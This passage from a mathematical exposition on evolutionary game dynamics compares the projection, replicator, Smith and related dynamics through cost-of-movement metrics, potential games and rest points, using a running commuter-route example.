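In 1991 the economist Daniel Friedman described a "linear dynamic" that has the same equation as the projection dynamic in the interior. It differs on the boundary, where unused strategies always stay unused. The share of each strategy in use changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average payoff of the strategies in use. In the table above, this gives $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$ in all three rows, even when strategy 3 would earn 4.

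If all commuters are on route 1, they stay there under Friedman's version, even though route 2 would save each driver 30 minutes. Lahkar and Sandholm note that the two dynamics are identical only in games where no unused strategy ever earns more than the average of those in use. Friedman's version would suit a setting in which people forget an abandoned strategy or can no longer obtain it. It suits commuters less well because they can still see the unused route on a map.

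### The target projection dynamic

Another relative comes from a 1994 transport model by Friesz and colleagues. Let $P(y)$ be the population state closest to the point $y$. The target projection dynamic is

$$\dot x = P\big(x + F(x)\big) - x .$$

It adds the payoffs to the current shares, finds the nearest population state and moves towards it. The projection dynamic instead looks for the nearest feasible motion from where the population already is. Sorin and Wan (2015), in *Finite Composite Games*, call the two versions "global" and "local" and state how they are related:

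$$\text{projection motion at } x = \lim_{\delta\to0^+} \frac{P\big(x + \delta F(x)\big) - x}{\delta}.$$

The target projection dynamic and the projection dynamic therefore agree when payoffs are small enough. At the shares $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ with payoffs $(0.1, 0.2, 0.4)$, adding the payoffs to the shares gives $(0.7, 0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting 0.233 from each component gives the target $(0.467, 0.267, 0.267)$, and the motion is the same as under the projection dynamic. With payoffs ten times as large, the sum is $(1.6, 2.3, 4.1)$, and the nearest population state has everyone using strategy 3. The motion is then $(-0.6, -0.3, 0.9)$, as under the best response dynamic, while the projection dynamic gives $(-4/3, -1/3, 5/3)$. Measuring travel time in seconds instead of minutes can thus change the direction of motion under the target projection dynamic, but it changes only the speed under the projection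 dynamic.

The target projection dynamic has no jump at the boundary. Because every component of the target is at least zero, strategy $i$ loses users at a rate of at most $x_i$, and the outflow slows down as the strategy empties. Tsakas and Voorneveld (2007), in *The target projection dynamic*, prove that its solutions exist, are unique and depend continuously on the starting state. They also derive it from individual choice. A revising agent picks a mixed strategy $y$, a list of probabilities for the available strategies, that maximises

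$$\sum_i y_iF_i(x) - \frac12\sum_i (y_i - x_i)^2 .$$

The first term is the expected payoff, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the status quo. Completing the square shows that the best choice is the point closest to $x + F(x)$, so agents who revise at rate one produce the target projection dynamic.

This cost is hard to interpret for a large population. It depends on the difference between one agent's probabilities and the strategy shares among everyone else, and Lahkar and Sandholm see little reason for a driver to care about that difference. They find the model more suitable for a single player learning in a repeated game, where $x$ is the player's own current mixed strategy and the cost reflects a reluctance to change habits. Tsakas and Voorneveld's published version from 2009 presents the dynamic as a model of this kind of learning.

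## Distance and cost of movement on the simplex

The projection dynamic selects the feasible motion closest to the payoffs in ordinary distance. The replicator dynamic does the same under a different measure of distance, in which a change of one percentage point in a strategy's share counts for more when the strategy is rare. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm derive both equations from a single problem, maximising the gain from movement minus its cost.

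### Gain minus cost

Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be a possible motion, meaning a list of rates of change that sum to zero. Its gain is $\sum_i F_iz_i$, the rate at which the average payoff would rise if payoffs stayed at their current values. Its cost $C(z; x)$ is quadratic in $z$, so doubling the speed quadruples the cost, and it may depend on the population state. In the interior of the simplex, the dynamic is

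$$\dot x = \text{the } z \text{ with } \textstyle\sum_i z_i = 0 \text{ that maximises } \sum_i F_i z_i - C(z; x).$$

The simplest cost is $\frac12\sum_i z_i^2$. To respect the constraint, subtract $\mu\sum_i z_i$, where $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each $z_i$ to zero:

$$F_i - z_i - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_i = F_i - \mu .$$

The rates sum to zero only if $\mu = \frac1n\sum_j F_j$, which gives the projection dynamic. If the cost is $\frac12\sum_i z_i^2/x_i$ instead, the same steps give

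$$F_i - \frac{z_i}{x_i} - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_i = x_i(F_i - \mu).$$

Because the shares sum to one, the constraint now requires $\mu = \sum_j x_jF_j$, and the result is the replicator dynamic. In both cases, a strategy's share stays constant when its payoff equals $\mu$.

The first cost is called Euclidean and the second Shahshahani, after the mathematician who introduced its geometry in 1979. For shares $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and payoffs $(1, 2, 4)$, each motion does better than the other under its own cost.

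| | Projection motion | Replicator motion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $x$ | (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) |
| Gain | 4.67 | 0.84 |
| Gain minus Euclidean cost | 4.67 − 2.33 = 2.33 | 0.84 − 0.10 = 0.74 |
| Gain minus Shahshahani cost | 4.67 − 15.56 = −10.89 | 0.84 − 0.42 = 0.42 |

Strategy 3 accounts for 13.9 of the total cost of 15.56, because a tenth of the population plays it and its share is rising at the rate 5/3.

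The cost of the best motion is exactly half its gain. If the cost were less than half, moving faster in the same direction would be better, and if it were more, moving more slowly would be better. Standing still has no gain and no cost, so the best motion never has a negative gain. In every dynamic of this kind, growth rates therefore correlate positively with payoffs, as they do under Smith's rule.

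The Shahshahani cost describes how hard it is to shift the population's shares, given how agents find alternatives and decide to revise. Agents do not incur this cost themselves. The imitation protocols behind the replicator dynamic produce different numbers of switches, but the population's motion and its cost are the same under all of them. Under imitation, a rare strategy grows slowly because few agents can pass it on, and it shrinks slowly because few agents can leave it.

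Wang and colleagues interpret the cost more literally. Their agents are creators on a video platform, who may have to learn new production skills or rebuild an audience when they change the kind of content they make. These barriers would explain why movement is slow, but not why its cost should follow the Shahshahani formula, since learning to make cooking videos takes about as long whether many or few creators already make them.

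### Unit balls near an edge

A quadratic cost also defines a length. The length of a motion $z$ at the state $x$ is the square root of twice its cost:

$$\|z\|_x = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2} \quad\text{(Euclidean)}, \qquad \|z\|_x = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2/x_i} \quad\text{(Shahshahani)}.$$

A rule that measures lengths and angles at every state and varies smoothly between states is called a Riemannian metric, which is why Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call the whole class "Riemannian game dynamics".

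To picture a metric, we can draw its unit ball at each state, which contains every motion of length one or less. The ball shows how much the population shares can change in each direction for the same length. With three strategies, the Euclidean balls are discs of the same size everywhere on the triangle. The Shahshahani ball is a disc only at the centre, where all shares are equal.

Near an edge, the Shahshahani ball is long and thin. Suppose strategy 3 has a share of 1 per cent and the other two have 49.5 per cent each. A motion of length one parallel to the edge transfers agents from strategy 1 to strategy 2 at a rate of 0.50. A motion of the same length that takes agents equally from strategies 1 and 2 increases the share of strategy 3 at a rate of only 0.10. If strategy 3 had a share of one hundredth of a per cent, that rate would be 0.01, while the rate along the edge would barely change.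 The same limits apply to motions towards the edge.

The square of the Shahshahani length has a simple meaning:

$$\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{x_i} = \sum_i x_i\left(\frac{z_i}{x_i}\right)^2 .$$

Under the Shahshahani metric, the cost of movement is the squared percentage growth rate of each strategy, averaged over the population. Doubling a strategy's share from 1 to 2 per cent is a small absolute change but a large percentage change. Statisticians know the same metric as the Fisher information metric, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) points out. That paper uses gain minus cost for populations described by a density and allows a general weighting function in place of $x_i$.

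### Raising or lowering the cost of rarity

The cost $\frac12\sum_i z_i^2/x_i^{\,p}$ includes the two metrics as special cases and gives others as $p$ varies. Solving for the best motion in the same way gives the $p$-replicator dynamics. The exponent determines how much greater the cost is of changing a rare strategy's share than a common one's. For strategies with shares of 60 and 10 per cent, the cost of the same absolute change is $6^p$ times as large for the second. This factor is 1 for the projection dynamic ($p = 0$), 6 for the replicator dynamic ($p = 1$) and 36 at $p = 2$.

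Bayer and Lagarias studied the case $p = 2$, known as "log-barrier dynamics", as an optimisation method in 1989. The name comes from the function $-\sum_i \log x_i$, which rises to infinity at the boundary of the simplex and whose second derivatives are the weights $1/x_i^2$. Similarly, the replicator weights $1/x_i$ are the second derivatives of $\sum_i x_i\log x_i$, and the constant projection weights are those of $\frac12\sum_i x_i^2$.

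Mertikopoulos and Sandholm plot the family in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the population moves around the centre in closed loops. At $p = 0$ the loops inside the triangle are circles. As $p$ grows, the loops flatten along the edges, because motion towards or away from an edge counts as increasingly long compared with motion along it. At $p = 5$ the outer loops are nearly triangles.

Values of $p$ between 0 and 1 cause a mathematical difficulty. Take two strategies with constant payoffs of 1 and 0, and let everyone start on the worse one. At $p = 1/2$ the equation is

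$$\dot x_1 = \frac{\sqrt{x_1x_2}}{\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}} .$$

In one solution, $x_1$ stays at zero forever. In another, strategy 1 starts to grow immediately and takes over the whole population after four units of time. In others, it stays at zero for a while before growing. The equation doesn't determine which of these happens, since its right-hand side is not Lipschitz continuous at $x_1 = 0$.

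The cost doesn't have to be a power of the share. With any positive weighting function $\phi$, the cost $\frac12\sum_i z_i^2/\phi(x_i)$ leads to

$$\dot x_i = \phi(x_i)\left(F_i - \frac{\sum_j \phi(x_j)F_j}{\sum_j\phi(x_j)}\right).$$

Harper studied these equations in 2011 as "escort replicator dynamics". For example, the weighting $\phi(x_i) = x_i + 0.05$ is close to the replicator weighting for popular strategies, but it bounds the cost of changing a very rare one. In the running example it gives a motion of about $(-0.45, 0.11, 0.35)$. The rarest strategy grows more than three times as fast as strategy 2, compared with twice as fast under the replicator dynamic.

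All these costs treat each strategy separately. The nested replicator dynamic needs a cost that also depends on which strategies are similar. In the earlier example with two motorway routes and one back-road route, moving drivers between the motorway routes at a rate $s$ costs $2.5s^2$, the same as under the Shahshahani metric. Moving them from route 1 to route 3 costs about $11.4s^2$ instead of $5.8s^2$, because this also changes the total number of drivers on the motorway.

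### Potential games and steepest ascent

In some games, all payoff differences are the slopes of a single function $V$ of the population state. These are potential games, and $V$ is the potential. In Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's definition,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} = F_i(x) \quad\text{for every strategy } i.$$

Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ raises the potential $V$ by about $\varepsilon(F_j - F_i)$, so any such move to a strategy with a higher payoff increases $V$.

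The commuters play a potential game with

$$V(x) = -\big(10x_1 + 20x_1^2\big) - \big(20x_2 + 10x_2^2\big) - \big(40x_3 + 5x_3^2\big).$$

If we add drivers to empty roads one at a time and record each driver's delay only at the moment of joining, the potential is minus the average of these delays. It is −24.15 in the 60–30–10 state and reaches its maximum, −22.5, at the Nash equilibrium. The average travel times in these two states are longer, 32.3 and 30 minutes, because they include the delay that later drivers cause to earlier ones.

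When players are matched at random and the payoff matrix is symmetric, both players in a match earn the same amount, and half the average payoff serves as a potential. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no potential, because its players can keep switching to better-paid strategies until the population returns to its starting state. This would be impossible if every such switch raised the same function.

In a potential game, the gain $\sum_i F_iz_i$ is the rate at which $V$ rises. Motions of equal length have equal cost, so the motion the dynamic selects must have the largest gain among all motions of its length. The population therefore climbs the potential in the steepest direction, as measured by the metric in the cost. This metric gives ordinary distance for the projection dynamic and Shahshahani distance for the replicator dynamic.

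Sandholm and colleagues illustrate this with a coordination game in which $F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2, 3x_3)$. Two people who meet earn 1, 2 or 3 if both use strategy 1, 2 or 3, and nothing if their strategies differ. The potential is

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\big(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + 3x_3^2\big).$$

$V$ has a peak at every corner of the triangle, with heights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Sandholm and colleagues plot the projection dynamic over the contour lines of $V$. In the interior, its paths cross the contour lines at right angles, always following the steepest way up.

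At the state $(0.68, 0.10, 0.22)$, the payoffs are $(0.68, 0.20, 0.66)$, and the two dynamics climb in different directions.

| | Projection | Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $x$ | (0.167, −0.313, 0.147) | (0.036, −0.043, 0.007) |
| Rise in $V$ per unit of Euclidean length | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| Rise in $V$ per unit of Shahshahani length | 0.139 | 0.143 |

These differences are small, but the two paths lead to different peaks. Under the replicator dynamic, strategy 1 takes over the population. In this game each strategy's payoff is a fixed multiple of its share, so the payoff grows at the same percentage rate as the share. A strategy that starts with the highest payoff therefore stays ahead, and its lead increases. Under the projection dynamic, strategies 1 and 3 gain users at nearly equal rates as strategy 2 empties. Strategy 3's payoff rises three times as much per new user as strategy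 1's, so it soon becomes the higher of the two, and strategy 3 ends up with the whole population. Steepest ascent is a local property and does not determine which peak the population reaches.

The replicator's version of steepest ascent comes from population genetics. In 1958 Kimura described natural selection among genes as the change that increases average fitness fastest among changes of a fixed size. In the terms used here, he set the squared Shahshahani length equal to the variance of payoffs in the population. The replicator motion has this squared length because its percentage growth rates are the deviations $F_i - \bar F$ from the average payoff. In the earlier example with payoffs $(1, 2, 4)$, the squared length and the variance are both 0.84.

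### The simplex as part of a sphere

Akin found in 1979 that the Shahshahani metric is ordinary distance on a curved surface. He replaced each share $x_i$ with the coordinate

$$y_i = 2\sqrt{x_i} .$$

Since $\sum_i y_i^2 = 4\sum_i x_i = 4$, the new points lie on a sphere of radius 2. With three strategies, the flat triangle becomes the eighth of the sphere on which all coordinates are nonnegative. A small change in $x_i$ changes $y_i$ by $1/\sqrt{x_i}$ times as much, so

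$$\sum_i \dot y_i^{\,2} = \sum_i \frac{\dot x_i^{\,2}}{x_i},$$

and the ordinary length of a motion on the sphere equals its Shahshahani length on the simplex.

The transformation enlarges changes in the shares of rare strategies. When a share rises from 1 to 4 per cent, its coordinate rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The same three-point rise from 49 to 52 per cent raises the coordinate by only about 0.04. Any two corners of the triangle are a quarter of a great circle apart on the sphere, a distance of $\pi$.

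Sandholm and colleagues prove directly, without differential geometry, that the replicator dynamic becomes ordinary steepest ascent on this sphere. The main steps are short. The replicator equation in the new coordinates is

$$\dot y_i = \frac{\dot x_i}{\sqrt{x_i}} = \sqrt{x_i}\,(F_i - \bar F) = \tfrac12 y_i(F_i - \bar F).$$

As a function of $y$, the potential has slope $\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{dx_i}{dy_i} = \frac12 y_iF_i$ in the direction of coordinate $i$. Following these slopes would take the population off the sphere. Subtracting the part that points away from the centre, $\frac12 y_i\bar F$, keeps the population on the sphere and gives the replicator equation. In the coordination game, the potential on the sphere is $\frac{1}{32}(y_1^4 + 2y_2^4 + 3y_3^4)$. The replicator dynamic's paths cross the contour lines of this potential at right angles, as the projection dynamic's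 paths do on the flat triangle.

The sphere also helps with games that have no potential. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) studies games among a few players, each of whom adjusts a mixed strategy by the replicator equation. Candogan and others had already split every such game into a potential part, where the players' interests agree, and a harmonic part, where the incentives to move towards any combination of strategies balance the incentives to move away from it. Legacci and colleagues looked for games in which the dynamic preserves volume, so that a set of starting points neither shrinks nor expands as it moves. Ordinary volume on the simplex did not work for the replicator equation, but with Shahshahani volume, the volume-preserving games are exactly the harmonic ones.

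### A cost that depends on direction

The Smith dynamic does not fit this construction. At a fixed state, a Riemannian dynamic responds linearly to payoffs, so reversing every payoff difference reverses the motion exactly. Suppose 90 per cent of agents use strategy 1 and 10 per cent use strategy 2. Under the Smith dynamic, strategy 1 gains users at a rate of 0.1 if its payoff is one unit higher than strategy 2's, and loses them at a rate of 0.9 if its payoff is one unit lower.

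A short calculation, not taken from a published source, shows what kind of cost the Smith dynamic needs. Instead of attaching a cost to the net motion $z$, attach one to each flow. Let $f_{ij} \ge 0$ be the flow from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$, let $m_{ij}$ be the flow weight from the switching rule, and maximise

$$\sum_{i,j}\left( f_{ij}\,(F_j - F_i) - \frac{f_{ij}^{\,2}}{2m_{ij}}\right).$$

The first terms add up to the same gain as before. Each flow appears in only one term, so it can be chosen separately. If $F_j > F_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $f_{ij} = m_{ij}(F_j - F_i)$. Otherwise the best flow is zero. Hence

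$$f_{ij} = m_{ij}\,[F_j - F_i]_+ .$$

These are the flows of the weighted switching rule. The weights $x_i$, $x_ix_j$ and $1/n$ therefore give the Smith, replicator and projection dynamics. For the replicator and projection dynamics, the flow costs add up to the costs that Mertikopoulos and Sandholm use. In the running example, the totals are 0.42 and 2.33, respectively, as in the first table.

If each user of strategy $i$ switches to $j$ at the rate $\rho_{ij}$, the flow is $x_i\rho_{ij}$ and its cost per user is $\rho_{ij}^2/(2a_{ij})$. Under the Smith dynamic, this cost is $\rho_{ij}^2/2$ for everyone. Under the replicator dynamic, it is higher when $j$ is rare, because rare strategies are hard to find. Under the projection dynamic, it is lower when $i$ is rare.

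With two strategies, the difference between Smith and the others reduces to the cost of moving agents at a rate $s$ in each direction.

| | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 1 | At shares of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | $s^2/(2x_1)$ | $s^2/(2x_2)$ | $0.56s^2$ and $5s^2$ |
| Replicator | $s^2/(2x_1x_2)$ | $s^2/(2x_1x_2)$ | $5.56s^2$ both ways |
| Projection | $s^2$ | $s^2$ | $s^2$ both ways |

Under the Smith dynamic, leaving the popular strategy costs a ninth as much as leaving the rare one, because the switching is spread over nine times as many agents. A Riemannian metric can't reproduce these costs, since it gives a motion and its reverse the same length (squaring removes the sign). The Smith unit ball at this state extends to a rate of 0.95 away from the popular strategy and 0.32 away from the rare one.

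Geometers call a structure that assigns lengths of this kind a Finsler structure. The lengths need not come from a quadratic formula and may depend on whether the population moves forwards or backwards. *Nonlocal-interaction equation on graphs* (Esposito, Patacchini and colleagues, 2019) uses such a structure to study mass that moves between the points of a network so as to lower its energy. The cost of each flow depends on the amount of mass at its origin, as in the Smith calculation. The resulting distance is a "quasi-metric", because the distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back. If the points are strategies, all connections have the same weight, and payoffs are the slopes of minus the energy, then the paper's equation is the Smith dynamic of a potential game, slowed by a constant factor.

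Esposito and colleagues also explain that they did not use a symmetric weight, such as the average of the amounts at the two ends, because mass could then flow out of an empty point and make the amount there negative. The Smith weight prevents this because the outflow from a strategy falls to zero as its number of users does, but it still lets agents move to an empty strategy.

The asymmetry can disappear in a limit. *Graph-to-local limit for the nonlocal interaction equation* (2023) connects the Finsler description on a network with a Riemannian one in continuous space. When mass moves only between points that are very close together, the two ends of each move typically have nearly the same density, so it hardly matters which end determines the cost. The three commuting routes are far from that limit because their shares can differ widely.

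### The Smith dynamic as optimal transport

Chow and colleagues nevertheless obtain the Smith dynamic as steepest ascent under what they describe as a Riemannian metric. They start from optimal transport, the study of how to rearrange a distribution at the lowest cost. In their model, the population can move only along the links of a strategy graph, which connects each strategy to those its users can switch to. The distance between two population states depends on the lowest-cost path of flows that turns one into the other. Their payoff-dependent weight, the share of the strategy with the lower payoff, corresponds to $m_{ij}$ in the cost of a flow.

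In the 2017 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues, steepest ascent in this metric gives exactly the Smith dynamic when all strategies are linked and there is no noise. The 2019 journal version divides each weight by the number of links at the strategy with the lower payoff, which in this case slows the dynamic by a constant factor.

The result doesn't contradict the two-strategy calculation, because the metric depends on payoffs. Suppose the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and strategy 1 has the higher payoff. The weight is then the share of strategy 2, and moving agents at a rate $s$ costs $5s^2$ in either direction. This equals the Smith cost of moving from strategy 2 to strategy 1, which is the move agents make. It differs from the Smith cost of the opposite move, $0.56s^2$, but agents don't make that move. If strategy 2 has the higher payoff instead, the metric changes and the cost becomes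 $0.56s^2$ in both directions.

In a given potential game, the state determines the payoffs, so the weights depend only on the state and Chow and colleagues can treat them as a metric. This metric generally differs from game to game, whereas the Euclidean and Shahshahani metrics are the same for every game. It also lacks the smoothness that Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's definition requires, because its weights jump when the payoff ranking changes. Chow and colleagues prove the steepest-ascent result only for potential games and note that in other games their equation is not a gradient flow "of any sort".

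Letting the metric depend on payoffs makes steepest ascent a much weaker property. Whenever a motion has a positive gain, some quadratic cost makes it the best motion available at that state. The best response dynamic, for example, also has such a cost at every state where it moves. What is specific to the Smith dynamic is the simple form of the weights, which are just the shares of the strategies that agents are leaving. They also give a simple formula for the speed of the climb. Without noise, the potential rises at the rate

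$$\dot V = \sum_{i,j} x_i\,[F_j - F_i]_+^{\,2},$$

the sum of the squared gains open to an agent, averaged over the population.

Whether the metric depends on payoffs matters for prediction. Wang and colleagues want to forecast how creators would respond to a reward scheme that a platform has not yet tried. They estimate the cost of movement from behaviour under earlier schemes and combine it with the new payoffs. This works only if the cost doesn't change with the payoffs, as their model assumes. If creators followed Smith's rule, a new scheme that changed the ranking of content categories would also change the metric, and the old estimates could be wrong. For example, if 90 per cent of creators were in one category, the response estimated while that category paid more would be 0.1 per unit of payoff difference. If the new scheme made the other category pay more, the true response would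 be nine times as large.

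## Unused strategies and rest points

The three weights differ most when a strategy has few users or none. The replicator weight $x_j$ is zero when nobody uses the target strategy, so no one can switch to it. The Smith weight is always one. The projection weight $1/(nx_i)$ grows without limit as the share of agents using the current strategy approaches zero. A game with two strategies and constant payoffs shows the consequences exactly.

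### Two strategies with constant payoffs

Suppose strategy 1 always pays 1, strategy 2 always pays 0, and strategy 1 starts with a share of $a$. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio $x_1/x_2$ grows at rate one, so $x_1$ follows an S-shaped curve. Under the Smith dynamic, each user of strategy 2 leaves at rate one, so $x_2$ decays exponentially. Under the projection dynamic, agents switch to strategy 1 at a total rate of 1/2 until none use strategy 2.

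| | Equation for $\dot x_1$ | Solution $x_1(t)$ | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | $x_1(1-x_1)$ | $\dfrac{a}{a+(1-a)e^{-t}}$ | 4.60 | 4.60 | 9.19 |
| Smith | $1-x_1$ | $1-(1-a)e^{-t}$ | 0.68 | 3.91 | 4.60 |
| Projection | $1/2$ | $a+t/2$, until it reaches 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.96 |

The totals depend on the speed convention. Doubling the replicator weight, which matches the three speeds at equal shares, would cut the replicator total to 4.60 as well. The convention doesn't affect how each total divides between the two halves. The replicator dynamic is slow at the start and the end, while the Smith dynamic is slow only at the end.

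If nobody uses strategy 1 at the start ($a = 0$), its share stays at zero under the replicator dynamic. Under the Smith dynamic, its share at time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t}$, and under the projection dynamic, everyone uses strategy 1 after two units of time.

### How strategies disappear and return

The replicator result holds in every game with continuous payoffs. Integrating the percentage growth rate gives

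$$x_i(t) = x_i(0)\,\exp\!\left(\int_0^t \big(F_i - \bar F\big)\,ds\right),$$

where $\bar F$ is the average payoff in the population. Payoffs are bounded, so the exponential is positive and finite at any finite time. A strategy with no users never gains any, and a strategy with users never loses them all, though its share may approach zero.

Under the Smith dynamic, a used strategy also keeps some users at every finite time. Each user leaves at a rate of at most $M$, the largest possible sum of gains, so $x_i(t) \ge x_i(0)e^{-Mt}$. This holds for the equation, but a finite population does abandon a bad strategy completely. If 10,000 agents all start on strategy 2 in the game above, the last one leaves after about 9.8 units of time on average.

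Under the Smith dynamic, an unused strategy gains users as soon as its payoff exceeds that of some strategy in use, even if it isn't the best available. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, suppose everyone starts on Rock. Paper's share grows as $1 - e^{-t}$ until it reaches one third at $t \approx 0.41$. Scissors then has a higher payoff than Rock, so some Rock players switch to it, although Paper's payoff is still the highest. Under the replicator dynamic, everyone would stay on Rock.

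Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, call dynamics innovative if strategies that nobody uses at the start can appear later, and give the Smith dynamic as a leading example. They note that when an unused best response appears, its growth rate per user is infinite, since its share rises from zero at a positive rate. If the dynamic depends continuously on the state, rare strategies that are nearly best also have very high growth rates per user. When strategy 1 in the two-strategy game has a share of 1 per cent, its growth rate per user is 99 under the Smith dynamic, 50 under the projection dynamic and 0.99 under the replicator dynamic. This advantage matters later for the survival of dominated strategies.

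Under the projection dynamic, strategies can disappear completely and come back. Suppose 90 per cent of a population plays Rock and 5 per cent each play Paper and Scissors. Scissors loses its last users after about 0.06 units of time. Rock players then move to Paper at a constant rate of 1/2. When Paper reaches one half, Scissors starts to earn more than the average payoff of Rock and Paper, so it returns, about 0.8 units of time after it disappeared.

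From then on, the population moves around a circle that touches the middle of each edge. Each strategy goes unused for an instant every 3.6 units of time. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note that the set of strategies in use can change infinitely often along a single solution.

### Existence and uniqueness of solutions

If payoffs are Lipschitz continuous, so are the right-hand sides of the replicator and Smith equations. The positive part in the Smith equation preserves Lipschitz continuity because $[d]_+$ never changes by more than $d$ does. Exactly one solution therefore starts from each state, and its velocity varies continuously.

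Replicator solutions also extend backwards in time without ever leaving the simplex, a property that Sandholm states for imitative dynamics in general. Smith solutions can leave the simplex when extended backwards. In the two-strategy game, if the population is evenly split now, strategy 1 had no users 0.69 units of time ago, and its share in the formula is negative before then.

Solutions of the projection dynamic can have kinks. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, Paper's growth rate drops abruptly from about 0.9 to 0.5 when Scissors' share reaches zero. Solutions can also merge. In the two-strategy game, a population that starts with 20 per cent on strategy 1 reaches full adoption after 1.6 units of time, and one that starts with 60 per cent reaches it after 0.8. Once both have reached full adoption, their states are identical. Under the Smith and replicator dynamics, by contrast, the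 formulas can always be solved for the starting share.

However, two solutions of the projection dynamic that start from the same state can't separate. Lahkar and Sandholm prove this by tracking the distance between two solutions. When one solution is at the boundary, the dynamic removes the part of the payoffs that would push it out of the simplex. Because the other solution is also in the simplex, this correction can bring the two closer but can't drive them apart. Only a difference in payoffs can drive them apart, and there is none if the solutions start together. By contrast, the equation with exponent $p = 1/2$ described earlier has no jump at the boundary, yet many solutions start from the same state.

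### Positive correlation and Nash stationarity

Two conditions connect a dynamic to the incentives in a game. Positive correlation requires that

$$\sum_i F_i(x)\,\dot x_i > 0 \quad\text{whenever } \dot x \ne 0.$$

Because the changes in shares sum to zero, this sum is $n$ times the covariance between payoffs and those changes, with each strategy weighted equally. The condition allows a strategy with an above-average payoff to shrink, as long as growth and payoffs are positively correlated across strategies. Sandholm calls it "as weak a condition as one could hope to be useful".

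Nash stationarity requires the rest points of the dynamic, the states where $\dot x = 0$, to be exactly the Nash equilibria. Positive correlation implies that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use earns the highest payoff, so no feasible motion can make the sum in the positive correlation condition positive, and the population must be at rest. For every rest point to be a Nash equilibrium, the population must also keep moving whenever someone could gain by switching.

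For the Smith dynamic, one calculation proves both conditions. Agents switch from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ at a total rate of $x_i[F_j-F_i]_+$, and each switch contributes $F_j-F_i$ to the sum, so

$$\sum_i F_i\dot x_i = \sum_{i,j} x_i\,(F_j-F_i)\,[F_j-F_i]_+ = \sum_{i,j} x_i\,[F_j-F_i]_+^{\,2} .$$

The last step uses the fact that $d\,[d]_+ = [d]_+^2$ for any number $d$. No term is negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. In that case, no strategy in use has a lower payoff than any other strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The population is at rest at a Nash equilibrium, where all the flows are zero, and moves at every other state, where the total is positive.

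The same calculation for the replicator dynamic replaces $x_i$ with the flow weight $x_ix_j$:

$$\sum_i F_i\dot x_i = \sum_{i,j} x_ix_j\,[F_j-F_i]_+^{\,2},$$

which equals the variance of payoffs in the population. The replicator dynamic therefore satisfies positive correlation too. But an unused strategy contributes nothing to the variance, however much it would pay. The sum is zero whenever all strategies in use earn the same payoff. Such states are called restricted equilibria, because they would be Nash equilibria if the unused strategies didn't exist.

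For the projection dynamic, the boundary formula gives a short proof. Each strategy in the set $\mathcal S$ changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average over the set, and the rest don't change. Subtracting this average from every payoff doesn't affect the sum, so

$$\sum_i F_i\dot x_i = \sum_i \dot x_i^{\,2},$$

which is positive whenever the population moves. If the population is at rest, every strategy in use earns the average. An unused strategy that paid more would join the set and grow, so there can't be one, and the state is a Nash equilibrium.

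### Rest points that are not equilibria

The three commuting routes, with travel times of $10 + 40x_1$, $20 + 20x_2$ and $40 + 10x_3$ minutes, have five restricted equilibria. All five are rest points of the replicator dynamic, but only one is a Nash equilibrium.

| Shares | Time on the routes in use | Fastest unused route |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 50 minutes | Route 2, 20 minutes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 40 minutes | Route 1, 10 minutes |
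| (0, 0, 1) | 50 minutes | Route 1, 10 minutes |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 42 minutes | Route 2, 20 minutes |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 30 minutes | Route 3, 40 minutes |

In the fourth row, every driver could save 22 minutes by taking route 2, but an imitator never learns of this route because no colleague drives it. Under Smith's rule with a weight of 0.01, each driver would switch to route 2 at a rate of 0.22 per month.

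Some games have no such extra rest points. In the coordination game with payoffs $(x_1, 2x_2, 3x_3)$, an unused strategy earns zero, so no one gains by switching to it. The replicator dynamic has seven rest points in this game, and all are Nash equilibria.

Sandholm doesn't regard the non-Nash rest points as natural predictions. They are never locally stable, and no solution that starts with every strategy in use can converge to one. Near such a point, some rare strategy has a higher payoff than the common ones, so its share grows exponentially. But he adds that the population must leave slowly, because a continuous dynamic moves slowly near its rest points.

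Suppose that one of the 10,000 commuters in the fourth row discovers route 2. With a replicator weight of $0.01x_j$, the route's share grows at a rate of about 22 per cent a month and takes about 21 months to reach 1 per cent. Tripling the weight to match the Smith speed at equal shares shortens this time to seven months. Under the Smith dynamic, the share reaches 1 per cent in less than two days.

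In a finite population, the discovery may be lost, and the risk depends on the imitation rule. Under pairwise proportional imitation, the driver on route 2 never copies anyone, since every other route is slower. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, drivers revise at the earlier rate of 0.01 per month for each minute of their own drive. The lone driver on route 2 then abandons it at a rate of 0.2 per month, while the other drivers together adopt it at 0.42 per month. The chance that route 2 loses all its users before it spreads is $0.2/0.42$, or about 48 per cent.

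### Adding direct comparison to imitation

Sandholm's reply to the extra rest points is that they come from relying exclusively on imitation. He considers hybrid protocols, under which agents usually imitate but sometimes consider a strategy directly, whether or not anyone uses it. Adding a small multiple of Smith's rule to pairwise proportional imitation gives

$$\rho_{ij} = (x_j + \varepsilon)\,[F_j - F_i]_+ ,$$

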